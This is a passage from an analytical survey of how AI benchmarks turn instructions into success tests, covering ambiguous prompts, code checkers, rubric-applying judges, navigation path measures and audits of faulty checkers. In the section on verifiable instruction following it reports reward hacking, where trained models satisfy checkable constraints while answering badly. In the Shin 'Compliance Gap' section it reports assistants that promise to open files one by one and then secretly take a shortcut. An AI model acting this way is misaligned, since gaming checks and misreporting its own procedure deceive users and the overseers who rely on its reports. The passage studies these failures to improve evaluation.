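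In some tasks, a real user would have no choice in mind yet. For example, someone who wants to see which shops are nearby will decide on one after looking. Sun and colleagues make such tasks definite in their benchmark by selecting the answer in advance. The agent's questions can then reveal only what the researchers chose, because there is no real user whose intention it could discover.

### Models as readers of the prompt

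AM-Bench and AmbiBench contain deliberate gaps, but a judge using an ordinary benchmark has to find accidental ones. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for accidental gaps in coding benchmarks as part of a wider audit of solutions that pass faulty tests. They have a language model find requirements that the existing tests don't check and write a new test for each. The benchmark's reference solution must pass the new test. If an agent's solution fails it, either the agent missed something it should have done or the prompt gave it no way to know about it.

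To decide which, Yao and colleagues treat the models that attempted the task as a sample of readers. They consider only solutions that passed the benchmark's original tests. A model *skips* a requirement $q$ if most of its solutions fail the new test for $q$, and $\rho(q)$ is the share of models that skip it. The requirement is ambiguous if

$$q \text{ is not stated in the prompt} \quad \text{and} \quad \rho(q) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

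Yao and colleagues don't fail a solution for missing an ambiguous requirement. They treat a requirement as ambiguous if the prompt omits it and fewer than half the models implement it. If at least half implement it, they conclude that a reader could have inferred it, and they fail the solutions that miss it. If the prompt states the requirement, they fail every solution that misses it, however many models do so. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark of tasks written from scratch, had at least one ambiguous requirement.

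One of the 29 concerns a scrolling log window. The prompt asks for a flag called `is_following_end` but doesn't define it. The flag could mean that the view is at the end of the log, or that the view is at the end and automatic scrolling is on. These readings differ only when automatic scrolling is off, and the original tests for the flag's initial value never checked that case. The reference solution requires automatic scrolling to be on, but all 30 agent solutions used only the position of the view.

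The models' solutions are useful evidence of whether the instruction settles the target. Each model had only the prompt and the existing code, with no information about which reading the author preferred, so a requirement that every model missed is probably not obvious. Comparing the solutions also takes little extra work, because they already exist.

But a solution doesn't show why the model skipped something. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that agents may recognize an unstated requirement and ignore it, since their training gives no credit for untested behavior and harnesses often tell them to make minimal changes. Models may also share the same misreading. Three of the six models in the audit are versions of Claude Opus and two are versions of GPT. If all six have passing solutions and the three versions of Opus miss the same requirement, only one more model has to miss it for the requirement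 to count as "ambiguous". A mistake that enough models share then no longer counts as a mistake, much as Smith's failure to carry became part of what he meant by "+".

Unanimity is also a strange sign of ambiguity, because an ambiguous prompt should split its readers. If 30 people read the prompt for the log window and all took the flag to describe the position of the view, we would normally say that the prompt has a fairly clear meaning which its author didn't intend. If the prompt is ambiguous, a judge might accept both versions of the flag, but a judge who goes by what reasonable readers understood would accept only the one that all 30 solutions used.

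A judge could test some of these explanations by asking the models, before they write any code, what value the flag should have when automatic scrolling is off. If a model gives the author's answer but then writes code that does something else, it understood the requirement and did not follow it. Asking a few programmers the same question would help show whether the models share a misreading.

### Rewriting, asking, accepting or dropping

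If two readings of the instruction are still plausible and require different outcomes, the judge can rewrite the instruction, let the agent ask for clarification, accept more than one outcome, or drop the item. The score means something different in each case.

Rewriting the instruction often takes little work. For the log window, Yao and colleagues suggest adding a sentence that defines the flag and an example with automatic scrolling off. The agents then have to run again, because it would be unfair to judge their old solutions by a sentence they hadn't seen. The new score measures how well agents follow the clarified instruction, but is weak evidence of how they handle the original wording. In AM-Bench, success was 76.5% on the complete versions and 25.0% with ambiguous goals, so a user who gives ambiguous goals shouldn't expect the higher figure. A judge can also clarify too much. Moving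 from AmbiBench's Standard level to its Detailed level adds both the steps and the order, so the agent no longer has to plan.

If the agent can ask questions, its score also depends on who answers them. Li, Wu and Chang (2026) studied this in *ClarEval* using 750 programming problems. They made three unclear versions of each by removing the goal, removing technical requirements or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Three engineers checked, among other things, that nobody could solve these versions without making assumptions, and about 12% of the items had to be discarded or rewritten. A script answered the agents' questions using the original problem. This makes the test repeatable, but it also means that the agent is still judged against the original problem, even though it appears to be consulting a user.

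GPT-4o, now an old model, solved 8.94% of the unclear coding problems without the missing information and 89.02% with it. Agents varied widely in how much of this information they could obtain by asking questions. GPT5-Coder recovered 95.1% of the missing requirements, and CodeLlama-70B recovered 38.5%.

Li and colleagues also report the average number of turns an agent takes to clarify a detail, since a user may not want to answer many questions. This average leaves out details the agent never clarified. Aider-GPT5 looks quicker than Claude Opus 4.1, at 1.58 turns against 1.90, but it recovered only 39.6% of the missing requirements, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.1. A judge who allows questions should report both what the agent found out and how much it asked.

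Asking helps only if the agent notices that something is missing. Huang and colleagues estimated the value of asking on AM-Bench. For each run in which an agent had asked a question, they replaced the result with the same system's average on the complete version, which assumes that the answer would have supplied everything missing. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. A missing goal is easy to notice, but a request that lacks a constraint may look complete.

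Accepting several outcomes is the natural choice when the runs are already finished or when the user really wouldn't mind. The target set becomes the union of the sets for the surviving readings:

$$T = T_A(i,c) \cup T_B(i,c)$$

When a test accepts more than one reading, a pass means only that the agent did something defensible, not that it did what a particular person meant. The test is also easier to pass, so its score isn't comparable with the score from a test that allows a single reading. The judge must apply each reading to the whole outcome. Suppose the list of reports runs from newest to oldest, and an agent archives the two newest reports and the one at the bottom. Each file is "last" in some sense, either most recent or lowest in the list, but the outcome satisfies neither reading. A test that checked the files one at a time would wrongly pass it.

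When the task is to answer a question, the agent can give several answers, and the judge has to decide whether the agent must cover every valid reading or just one. An earlier system that Saparina and Lapata compare with theirs scores 87.8% for finding at least one reading but 30.5% for finding them all. If one is enough, the judge should also penalize spurious answers, or an agent could pass by listing everything it can think of. An agent can rarely cover several readings when the task is an action, since it can't usefully archive one set of reports under each reading and let the user choose afterwards.

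Dropping an underspecified item avoids an unfair verdict, but the score then covers only instructions clear enough to keep. Without its 29 underspecified tasks, DeepSWE would have 84 left. The remaining tasks might be easier on average, because a long and complicated task gives its author more chances to leave something out. The judge should choose which items to drop before seeing how the agents did, and report how many were dropped. If the judge chose them based on the models' failures, as a strict application of Yao and colleagues' rule would require, the benchmark could lose requirements that were clear enough but that most current models neglect.

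## Turning a reading into a success test

Once the judge has a definite reading, someone or something still has to compare each run with it. A short program can check that "the three reports with the latest creation dates are in the archive folder", but it is much harder to check that "the summary suits a ten-year-old". Some benchmark designers choose the target first and then have someone describe it in words. Others use only instructions that code can check, or have a language model apply written criteria.

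All of these tests can be wrong in two ways. They can pass a run that doesn't satisfy the chosen reading (a *false pass*) or fail a run that does (a *false fail*).

### Choosing the target before writing the instruction

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced Room-to-Room, a benchmark that tests whether a simulated robot can follow directions through photographs of real buildings. The researchers' software picked a starting point and a goal, usually in different rooms, and found the shortest path between them. Paid workers then viewed each path in 3D and wrote directions to help "a smart robot" find the goal. This produced 21,567 instructions for 7,189 paths, about three for each.

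One path leaves an office and ends at office 359. In one set of directions, the robot turns left out of the office, turns left again at the hallway and enters the first office on the left. In another, it leaves the room, goes left and enters the first room on its left. Both have the same target because the benchmark sets the target by the path, not the wording. But the shorter version omits the second turn, so a careful reader might enter the wrong room. The benchmark would fail a robot that did this, even if a reasonable reader would say it had followed the directions.

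Anderson and colleagues tested how often people could find the target from the instructions. They gave 1,390 of the instructions to workers who could move around the building but couldn't see the path, and paid them a bonus for stopping within 3 meters of the goal. The workers succeeded 86.4% of the time. Some failures were the workers' own mistakes, and others came from bad directions, such as those in which the writer confused left and right. The average doesn't show which instructions were at fault. *Room-Across-Room* (2020), a later dataset, makes it easier to identify them because its 126,000 instructions come with records of people trying to follow them.

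The target can also be the output of a program. *LogicIF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds its benchmark, LogicIFEval, from programs that solve programming-contest problems. A language model replaces the meaningful names in each program with neutral ones, makes its logic more complicated and describes every step in ordinary language, using 662 words on average. The model under test receives the description and some input data, but not the program, and has to work through the steps in text without writing any code. Running the program on the same data gives the correct answers.

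Suppose a program adds up the numbers greater than 10 in a list. For the list 4, 10, 12, the correct answer is 12. If the description reads "add up the numbers that are 10 or more", a model that follows it exactly will answer 22 and fail. To catch such mistakes, five computer scientists from the research team compared the programs with their descriptions line by line. Two people examined each of the 426 instructions. They judged 97% of the descriptions complete and correct.

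This is good evidence that the descriptions are accurate, but weaker evidence that readers can recover the target from them, because the people checking could see the program. For example, someone who has just seen code that starts doubling once the number 10 appears may not notice that "double every number after the first 10" could also mean skipping ten numbers. Room-to-Room's human followers couldn't see the path, so their success rate is better evidence of whether the instructions were enough.

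### Using only instructions that code can check

In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the standard for an instruction like "write with a funny tone" is very unclear, so they built their benchmark, IFEval, from instructions that a simple program can check. Its 25 types of instruction include using at least a certain number of words, avoiding commas and writing entirely in lowercase. Each of its 541 prompts combines a request, such as thinking of a funny name for a time zone, with one or more of these instructions.

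A *success checker* is a program that inspects an output or final state and returns pass or fail. If the instruction is to avoid commas, the checker only has to search the response for one. In 2023, GPT-4 followed all the checkable instructions in 76.9% of test prompts. The best models now score close to 100%.

Even these simple instructions leave some room for interpretation. One of Zhou and colleagues' examples is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text prevent an exact match, although most people would accept the email. The researchers therefore report a loose score as well as a strict one. Their program removes the formatting marks, the first line and the last line in every combination, which gives eight versions of the response, including the original. The response passes the loose test if any version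 satisfies the instruction. GPT-4's loose score was 79.3%.

Removing the first line excuses a harmless opening like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also cause false passes, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the limit is 50 words, and a model writes an eight-word opening line followed by 48 words. The response fails the strict test, which counts all 56 words, but passes the loose one, which allows the opening to be left out.

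In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that most models had become good at IFEval's instructions but not as good at new ones. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraints, some from users and others written by the researchers. They kept only constraints they could easily check with a Python function, such as maintaining a 2:1 ratio of declarative to interrogative sentences.

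A simple checker for this could split the response $y$ after every period and question mark. It would count the pieces ending in a period as declarative, $D(y)$, and those ending in a question mark as interrogative, $Q(y)$. The verdict would then be

$$v(y) = \mathbf{1}\big[D(y) = 2\,Q(y)\big],$$

which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Consider the response "Dr. Patel has arrived. She is waiting outside. Shall we go?" A person would count two statements and one question, but this checker also counts "Dr." as a sentence, so it finds a ratio of 3:1 and fails the response.

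A programmer can fix this with a list of abbreviations, but other cases have no obvious right answer. "Tell me why." is a command that ends in a period, and "You're leaving?" is a question with the word order of a statement. The programmer also has to decide how to score a response that is a list without punctuation. Such a response passes the formula because it has no sentences of either kind, and zero is twice zero. Each of these decisions changes which responses are in the target set, but someone who sees only the final score won't know what the programmer decided.

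### Responses that satisfy the rule and miss the request

A more serious problem is that these checkers usually test only the added constraint. If a user makes a request $x$ and adds a constraint $c$, the target set under almost any sensible reading is

$$T_x \cap T_c,$$

the outcomes that answer the request and also meet the constraint. The checker tests for $T_c$ alone.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) show the consequences in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a request from IFBench with no added constraint, and three language models acting as judges rated its explanation 9.33 out of 10 on average. When the researchers added the constraint that the response must include exactly five numbers, the model's whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". The checker gave this full credit because it contains five numbers, but the judges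 rated it 2.00 as an answer to the request.

Among the leading models tested, those that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. This affects model comparisons because Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation service, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score.

Developers also use the checkers to train models, by rewarding responses that pass. Yoon and colleagues trained five small models this way. On average, the share of prompts on which the models satisfied every constraint rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. This is *reward hacking*, in which a system gets more reward without doing more of what the reward was meant to encourage. On prompts where a model had failed the checker before training and passed it afterwards, answer quality fell by 2.05 points, so in many of these cases the models seem to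 have passed by answering the request less well.

Some loss of quality may be unavoidable. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a request for a tiramisu recipe that doesn't use any word more than once. A good recipe is hard to write when "the" and "add" can each appear only once. A cook would probably prefer a clear recipe with a few repeated words, but someone who set the task as a word game would not. The checker fails any recipe that repeats a word, and Pyatkin and colleagues found that models trained on such checkers tend to put the constraint first.

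Yoon and colleagues explain what the checker misses using Bayes' rule. The probability of a response $y$, given the request and the constraint, satisfies

$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid y, x)\; p(y \mid x).$$

The checker is a proxy for the first factor on the right, whether the response meets the constraint. The reward has no proxy for the second factor, how likely the response would be if the user had made only the request. The response "No. 0 1 2 3 4," does well on the first factor and badly on the second.

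When the researchers rewarded the second factor too, the models learned to repeat predictable phrases. So the researchers set limits using two responses each model gave before training, one with the constraint and one without. A response that passes at least one check earns a small bonus if its likelihood under the request alone falls between those of the two earlier responses. If its likelihood is above both, it earns nothing. The models trained this way satisfied every constraint on 34.6% of prompts and kept their answer quality at 4.59. They passed fewer checks than the models trained on the checker alone, but a user would probably prefer them.

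This comparison depends on ratings from GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model that scored the answers in these training experiments. The researchers needed a language model because no simple program can check whether an explanation is good.

### Having a language model apply a rubric

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a human or a language model applies to an output. It can cover things that are hard to check with code, such as tone and audience. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared code with a language model by having each pick the better of two responses. When the worse response had broken a rule about length, format or keywords, code picked correctly 60.6% of the time and the language model 31.5%. When the problem was style or content, code was right 13.2% of the time and the language model 48.1%. Code was better at counting and matching, but neither method judged style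 and content well.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use both methods in *COMPLEXIF*, a benchmark in which the user gives instructions over the course of a conversation. Programs check 1,245 of its tasks, using constraints from IFBench. Another 1,471 tasks have rubrics, typically of about six items. Simple detectors check some of these items, and a language model judges the rest. A response passes a task only if it satisfies every item.

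Suppose a rubric item is "keep the persona of a tour guide" and a user asks about a castle. The agent answers in a guide's voice for three paragraphs, then gives the opening hours as a plain list. The item doesn't settle whether the list breaks the persona, so one judge might pass this response every time and another might fail it every time. Both would be consistent, but they would be applying different readings of the item.

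Xu and colleagues had three language models judge identical responses and found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points. The models' ranking stayed nearly the same, so they recommend paying more attention to the ranking than to the scores. This advice suits someone choosing between models, but it is less helpful to a museum that wants to know how often its chatbot will stay in character, because the answer depends on how the judge interprets staying in character.

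Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the tasks checked by programs, passing 48.4% of them, while Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the rubric tasks. Claude's lead may be partly due to the test using its own interpretation of the instructions. It wrote the rubric items and was one of the three judges, and Xu and colleagues kept a rubric task only if at least one of Claude's attempts satisfied every item.

In *RUBRICEVAL*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately language models judge single rubric items. They collected 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a real response and one criterion. Four models first judged the cases. When they disagreed on a case, they looked at it more closely, and it went into the easy set if all four then agreed. If they still disagreed, two more models reviewed their reasons, and the case went into the hard set if those two agreed. The researchers discarded the rest.

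The table gives the balanced accuracy of four judges on the hard set. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on responses that satisfy the criterion and its accuracy on those that don't, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Type of instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-5.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints on a response | 48.5 | 80.0 | 71.9 | 87.4 |
| Combined or nested requirements | 68.0 | 61.8 | 74.9 | 81.0 |
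| Spread over a conversation | 57.9 | 82.3 | 72.3 | 88.5 |
| Standing instructions from a system prompt | 49.5 | 79.4 | 70.0 | 82.4 |
| Overall | 56.0 | 75.9 | 72.3 | 84.8 |

GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as a judge, did little better than guessing, although it scored 84.4% on the easy set. Combined requirements were the hardest type of instruction for GPT-OSS 120B, one of the judges in ComplexIF, but the easiest for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. A judge's reliability may therefore depend on the type of instruction.

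The high score for o3 probably overstates its accuracy, because o3 was one of the two models used to determine the correct answers for the hard set. Two people who checked a sample of 160 cases from the whole benchmark agreed with its labels 85.0% of the time. Discarding the cases still in dispute also removed many of the criteria that reasonable judges could read in more than one way. Pan and colleagues' figures therefore mainly measure how well judges do when the answer is fairly clear.

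### Testing the final state or the route

A test must also check any steps the reading requires along the way. Room-to-Room doesn't check these. A run succeeds if the robot stops less than 3 meters from the goal, measured along the paths it can walk. A robot that stops in the hallway just outside office 359 could therefore pass, even if it was told to go inside.

An agent can also satisfy the rule by luck. One that ignored the instructions, turned in a random direction and took five steps forward succeeded on 13.2% of the test set. A judge should compare other agents' success rates with this figure rather than with zero.

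Anderson and colleagues had good reason to ignore the route because many of the instructions don't specify one, and they had told the writers that the robot only needed to reach the goal. But the route matters for some directions. In *Stay on the Path*, Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) criticized the usual measures for focusing on whether the robot reaches the goal, which leaves unclear how much the agents understand the language. Room-to-Room's paths are also the shortest ones to the goal, so a robot that just heads for the goal will look as if it is following the directions. Jain and colleagues joined existing paths to make longer, less direct ones, which they called Room-for-Room.

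When an instruction requires a robot to double back, its final position can be very misleading. Suppose a robot starts at the front door of a house, with a sofa 3 meters down the hall and a kitchen 9 meters down it, and is told, "Go to the kitchen, then come back and stop at the sofa." If it goes straight to the sofa and stays there, it ends in the right place without having visited the kitchen.

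*Path-fidelity* measures compare the robot's whole route with a reference route. One of the most common is normalized dynamic time warping, or nDTW, which Magalhaes and Jain (2019) introduced in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*. It matches the points on the two routes in order, in whatever way makes the total distance between matched points smallest. For a single run with reference route $R$ and actual route $Q$, the formula in *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) is

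$$\text{nDTW} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R|\, d_{th}}\right).$$

Here $\text{DTW}(R,Q)$ is that smallest total distance, $|R|$ is the length of the reference route (in this example, its number of points), and $d_{th}$ is the distance that counts as success (3 meters here). A perfect match scores 1.

If we mark a point every 3 meters, the reference route is 0, 3, 6, 9, 6, 3. The robot that skips the kitchen has the route 0, 3. The best matching pairs the last five reference points with the sofa, at distances of 0, 3, 6, 3 and 0, for a total of 12 meters. The robot's score is $\exp(-12/18)$, or 0.51. A second robot goes to the kitchen but stops one point too early on the way back, so its route is 0, 3, 6, 9, 6. Only the last reference point is away from its match, by 3 meters, so this robot scores $\exp(-3/18)$, or 0.85.

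A stricter version, SDTW, multiplies nDTW by 1 if the robot stops close enough to the goal and by 0 if it doesn't. The second robot stops exactly 3 meters from the sofa, just too far under Room-to-Room's rule, so its SDTW is 0. The robot that never went to the kitchen still scores 0.51. SDTW ranks the two robots in the opposite order from nDTW, so a judge has to decide whether visiting the kitchen or stopping at the sofa matters more. A judge who thinks both are required could instead check whether each robot reached the kitchen first and the sofa afterwards, and both robots would fail that test.

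Magalhaes and Jain report that people comparing routes preferred nDTW to the other measures. But nDTW can still penalize a robot for departing from the reference route in a way the instruction allows. If the kitchen has two doors and the instruction doesn't say which to use, a robot that takes one door loses points if the reference route goes through the other.

Outside navigation, judges often see only the agent's final answer, not how it got there. LogicIFEval partly solves this by asking the model to report details of its working, such as how many times a loop ran. GPT-5 got every output right on 93.4% of the instructions, but got both the outputs and these details right on only 85.0%. The difference may include cases where GPT-5 reached the right answer in the wrong way and cases where it followed the steps correctly but miscounted them.

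For some instructions, the output doesn't show whether the agent followed them. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) describes an auditor who tells an AI assistant to open each of fifty files individually, without scripts or other agents. The assistant agrees, then summarizes all fifty with a single command. If the summary is accurate, it may look just like one from an assistant that opened every file. The *tool-call log*, the system's record of the commands the assistant used, shows the difference.

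Shin tested six models, most of which are now old, and none followed this kind of instruction in any of 60 sessions under the default conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow it all ten times but never did. When Shin removed the tools that allowed the shortcut, compliance rose to about 75%. Nine people who read only the assistants' text failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which the assistant had complied.

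Shin argues that no observer could ever detect the problem from the text alone, citing a theorem that processing data can't add information to it. The theorem shows only that a judge can't get more information about the assistant's actions than the text contains. The text might still contain some, for example if the summary leaves out something obvious from the thirty-seventh file. Shin also claims that no earlier benchmark measured whether an AI system followed an instructed procedure, which seems inconsistent with the path-fidelity measures of 2019. The practical advice to check the log is still sound.

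A log can show that an assistant opened all fifty files one at a time, but not whether it ignored what they contain. Shin's benchmark guards against this by planting errors in the files for the assistant to find. Other procedures don't appear in a log of commands. If a doctor tells an assistant to consider several diagnoses before reaching a conclusion, the judge can ask for a written list of them, but the assistant could have written the list after reaching its conclusion.

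### What each method makes repeatable

| Method | What it makes repeatable | Interpretive choice it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Target chosen before the words | The goal or correct answer for each item | Whether the words are enough for a reader to find that target |
| Rule checked by code | The verdict on a given response | What counts as a word, a sentence or part of the answer, and whether the response must also answer the request |
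| Rubric applied by a language model | The list of criteria for each response | How strictly to read each criterion, and whose criteria they are |
| Distance to the goal | The measurement of where the run ended | How close is close enough, and whether the route matters |
| Similarity to a reference route | The comparison with one particular route | Which parts of that route the instruction required |
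| Check of the tool-call log | The record of what the agent did | Which actions count as following the procedure |

Judges can combine these methods. Suppose a user says, "Read each of the three newest reports, move them to the archive and write a friendly note to the team about what's in them." Code can check where the files are, a log can show whether the agent opened each one, and a language model can assess whether the note is friendly. The judge still has to define "newest" for the code, decide whether opening a file counts as reading it, and give the language model examples of a friendly note.

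## Checking the success test against the instruction

A judge who has turned "the three newest reports are in the archive folder" into code will probably try the code on a run that went well. This is a weak test because the code would also pass a run in which the agent archived every report. If the judge then requires the archive to hold exactly three files, the code will fail a correct run whenever the archive already had files in it.

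*What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) describes two controls for Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The checker should pass the task author's reference solution and fail an empty one. These controls are worth running because, of 125 tasks that no agent had honestly passed, 14 had a reference solution that failed too, and for another 21 there wasn't enough evidence that anyone could pass them. But a checker that gets both controls right may still reject other correct solutions or accept half-finished work.

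### A four-step audit

To find the errors that these controls miss, the judge can compare the checker with the instruction directly:

1. Write down what the instruction requires, without looking at the checker.
2. Write down what the checker accepts, working only from its code.
3. Construct an outcome that fits one description but not the other.
4. Ask someone who hasn't seen the code whether that outcome does what the instruction asks, and compare the answer with the checker's verdict.

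If $A$ is the set of outcomes the checker accepts, a false pass is an outcome in $A$ but not in $T_r(i,c)$, and a false fail is the reverse. A reference solution is normally in both sets, so running the checker on it can't reveal either kind of error.

Doing the first step before the second helps, because someone who has just read the code may assume its conditions are part of the instruction. For the reports, the judge might write "the three newest are in the archive and the others are where they were". The code checks only the first half of this, so the judge would construct an outcome in which the agent has archived every report.

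### SimAudit

*Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SimAudit, a system that uses AI models to carry out these steps on simulated robot tasks. The researchers used it to audit 142 tasks from three benchmarks with hand-written checkers: RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. RoboTwin 2.0 keeps a test scene only if a scripted expert passes it. This shows that the checker accepts the expert's way of doing the task, but not that it correctly judges trained robots, which may stop early or do the task differently.

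One task asks the robot to place an object on a stand. A language model read the code and found that the checker requires the object to be within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the last command to each gripper to be "open", but ignores the object's height. The model wrote a short program in which the robot picks up a computer mouse, holds it over the stand and receives the command to open its gripper. The checker passed the run at the next simulation step, while the mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand. A separate model, given images of the scene, the instruction and the checker's verdicts but not the code, judged that the robot had not done the task.

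SimAudit proposed 568 states, four for each task. The checker gave the verdict the model had predicted in 183 cases. The visual review rejected about two-thirds of these, often because the state could arise only if someone placed an object artificially, such as in mid-air. It also rejected cases where the checker had accepted a reasonable success and the first model had been too strict. After merging duplicates, Song and colleagues had 61 distinct defects in 49 tasks, of which 40 were false passes and 21 were false fails. Two human annotators confirmed all 61 and found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected cases.

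The model could propose at most four states for each task, so the checkers may well have other defects. But the audit cost only 78 cents and took 18 minutes per task.

### Causes of false passes and false fails

Song and colleagues sort the defects by cause.

| Cause | Example | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The checker omits a required condition | A robot told to shake a bottle passes after lifting it 3 cm | 17 | 0 |
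| The checker adds a condition | A robot told to pick up two bottles fails unless both are at the table's centre | 0 | 15 |
| The checker reads an indirect signal | The mouse above the stand passes because the gripper has received the command to open | 10 | 6 |
| The checker allows too large a region | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
| The checker decides too early | A stack of three blocks passes just before it topples | 3 | 0 |

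An indirect signal can cause both false passes and false failures. For example, RoboTwin 2.0 treats a gripper as open only if the last command was above 0.8. A robot that sets a cup on its coaster, lets go with a command of 0.7 and moves its arm away therefore fails.

The benchmarks also differ in which kind of error is more common. False passes make up 17 of the 18 defects in RoboCasa365, while false fails make up 9 of the 12 in RoboDojo. Someone who audited only one of them could easily conclude that simulated success rates are generally too high, or too low.

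Some of the false passes are less serious than they look. Ten of RoboTwin 2.0's defects let a robot pass while it is still holding the object. When Song and colleagues continued these ten runs with the command to open the gripper still active, every object ended up in the correct place. The benchmark stops a run at the first pass, so we can't tell from its record whether the robot would have let go.

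### How repairs changed the verdicts

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers, then scored the same runs by trained robot policies with the original and repaired versions. Across RoboTwin 2.0's 50 tasks, the verdict changed for 3.1% to 5.6% of each policy's runs. The largest change was on RoboDojo, where 10 of 110 verdicts (9.1%) changed for a policy called VPP. However, the researchers tested RoboDojo and RoboCasa365 only on tasks where they had already found a defect, so the share would presumably be lower across either whole benchmark.

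Repairing the checkers didn't change the policies' rankings on any of the three benchmarks, but it changed some scores on single tasks a lot. The policy X-VLA fell from 95% to 20% at clicking a bell, because the original checker had counted the many runs in which its gripper stopped above the bell without touching it. Another policy, Evo-1, had scored zero at moving a stapler onto a pad because the original checker rejected staplers that were a few degrees off a required angle. With the repaired checker, Evo-1 succeeded in most runs.

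Song and colleagues' repair rule needs some scrutiny. They add any condition that the instruction states but the checker doesn't test, and remove "every condition that the instruction does not mention". This gives a sensible result for the two-bottle task. *BiCAT* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, summarizes that task as picking up one bottle with each arm simultaneously, which implies nothing about the centre of the table.

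Applying the rule generally, though, means reading every instruction literally, and people leave out much of what they expect. Someone who says "Put the glasses in the cupboard" expects the glasses to stay intact but doesn't say so. If the original checker tested for breakage, the rule would remove that test, and a robot that broke the glasses by throwing them into the cupboard could pass. A judge who goes by the conventional meaning of the words might accept this, but one who goes by what the user meant, or by what a reasonable reader would understand, would not.

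Song and colleagues don't apply the rule so literally themselves. Their repaired checkers require success to last for one second, although an instruction to stack three blocks says nothing about how long the stack must stand. They were right to add this, because hardly anyone would count a falling stack as a success. It would be more consistent to remove a condition only if a reader who hasn't seen the checker would accept an outcome that violates that condition.

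The validation wouldn't reliably catch a repair that removed too much. It confirmed that the repaired checkers accept 1,233 runs by the scripted experts, but removing a condition can only make a checker easier to pass. A tester would have to try an outcome like the broken glasses to detect the mistake.

### An audit of 150 failed runs

An auditor can also start from runs that a benchmark has already scored. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 published runs in which agents used websites or desktop software and the benchmark recorded a failure. They concluded that 23 of the verdicts, or 15.3%, were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). Sixteen (10.7%) were false fails, and the other seven (4.7%) involved broken tasks, which the agent couldn't have completed as supplied. They could not settle another five verdicts from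 the published evidence.

In one false fail, an agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, but the checker rejected its answer. One broken task asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. The agent didn't reach that target, so the verdict isn't a false fail as the term is used here, but we can't learn anything about the agent's ability from it.

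Error rates varied across the five benchmarks. WebArena had five false fails in 23 runs, and WorkArena had no wrong verdicts in 24. With so few runs, though, WorkArena's true error rate could be above 10%.

GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet each labelled all 150 runs independently, using screenshots and records of the agents' reasoning and actions. Two groups of people then labelled 104 runs without seeing the models' labels or each other's. These were the 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the reason for the failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. If the two groups agreed, their label stood. Otherwise a majority vote decided. The remaining 46 labels rest only on agreement between the two models, so a mistake that both models made would have gone unnoticed.

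The result also depends on who does the labelling. On the 104 runs that everyone labelled, Claude found 7.7% of the verdicts wrong, one human group found 20.2%, and GPT-5.5 and the other human group each found 13.5%. The confidence interval for the main result doesn't include this variation, because it covers only the chance involved in sampling the runs. The spread would probably be narrower across all 150 runs, since the 104 include every run that the models labelled differently.

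The labellers' findings also depend on the evidence they have. Without screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 false fails instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10.

Dong and colleagues sampled only failures and did not look for false passes, so their figures can't be used to correct an agent's success rate. Suppose an agent passes 40 of 100 tasks. If 10.7% of its 60 failures were false fails, about six more runs should have passed, which would raise its score to 46%. But six false passes among the 40 successes would bring it back to 40%.

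### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

The sample matters just as much in two audits by OpenAI. SWE-bench gives an agent a real problem report from an open-source software project and the code as it was before the fix. The agent's solution has to pass hidden tests, including tests written for the original developers' fix. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that engineers had already screened for unfair tests.

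OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that many unfair tests survived the screening. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any that they flagged. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the problem description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

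In one problem, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never names, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. Another problem describes one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests check for three fixes because the original developers had fixed three bugs in that function at once.

The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only 138 of the 500 problems and chose ones that a capable model had trouble solving. The figure represents 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. The sample was also poorly suited to finding false passes, since models tend to solve problems whose tests are too lenient.

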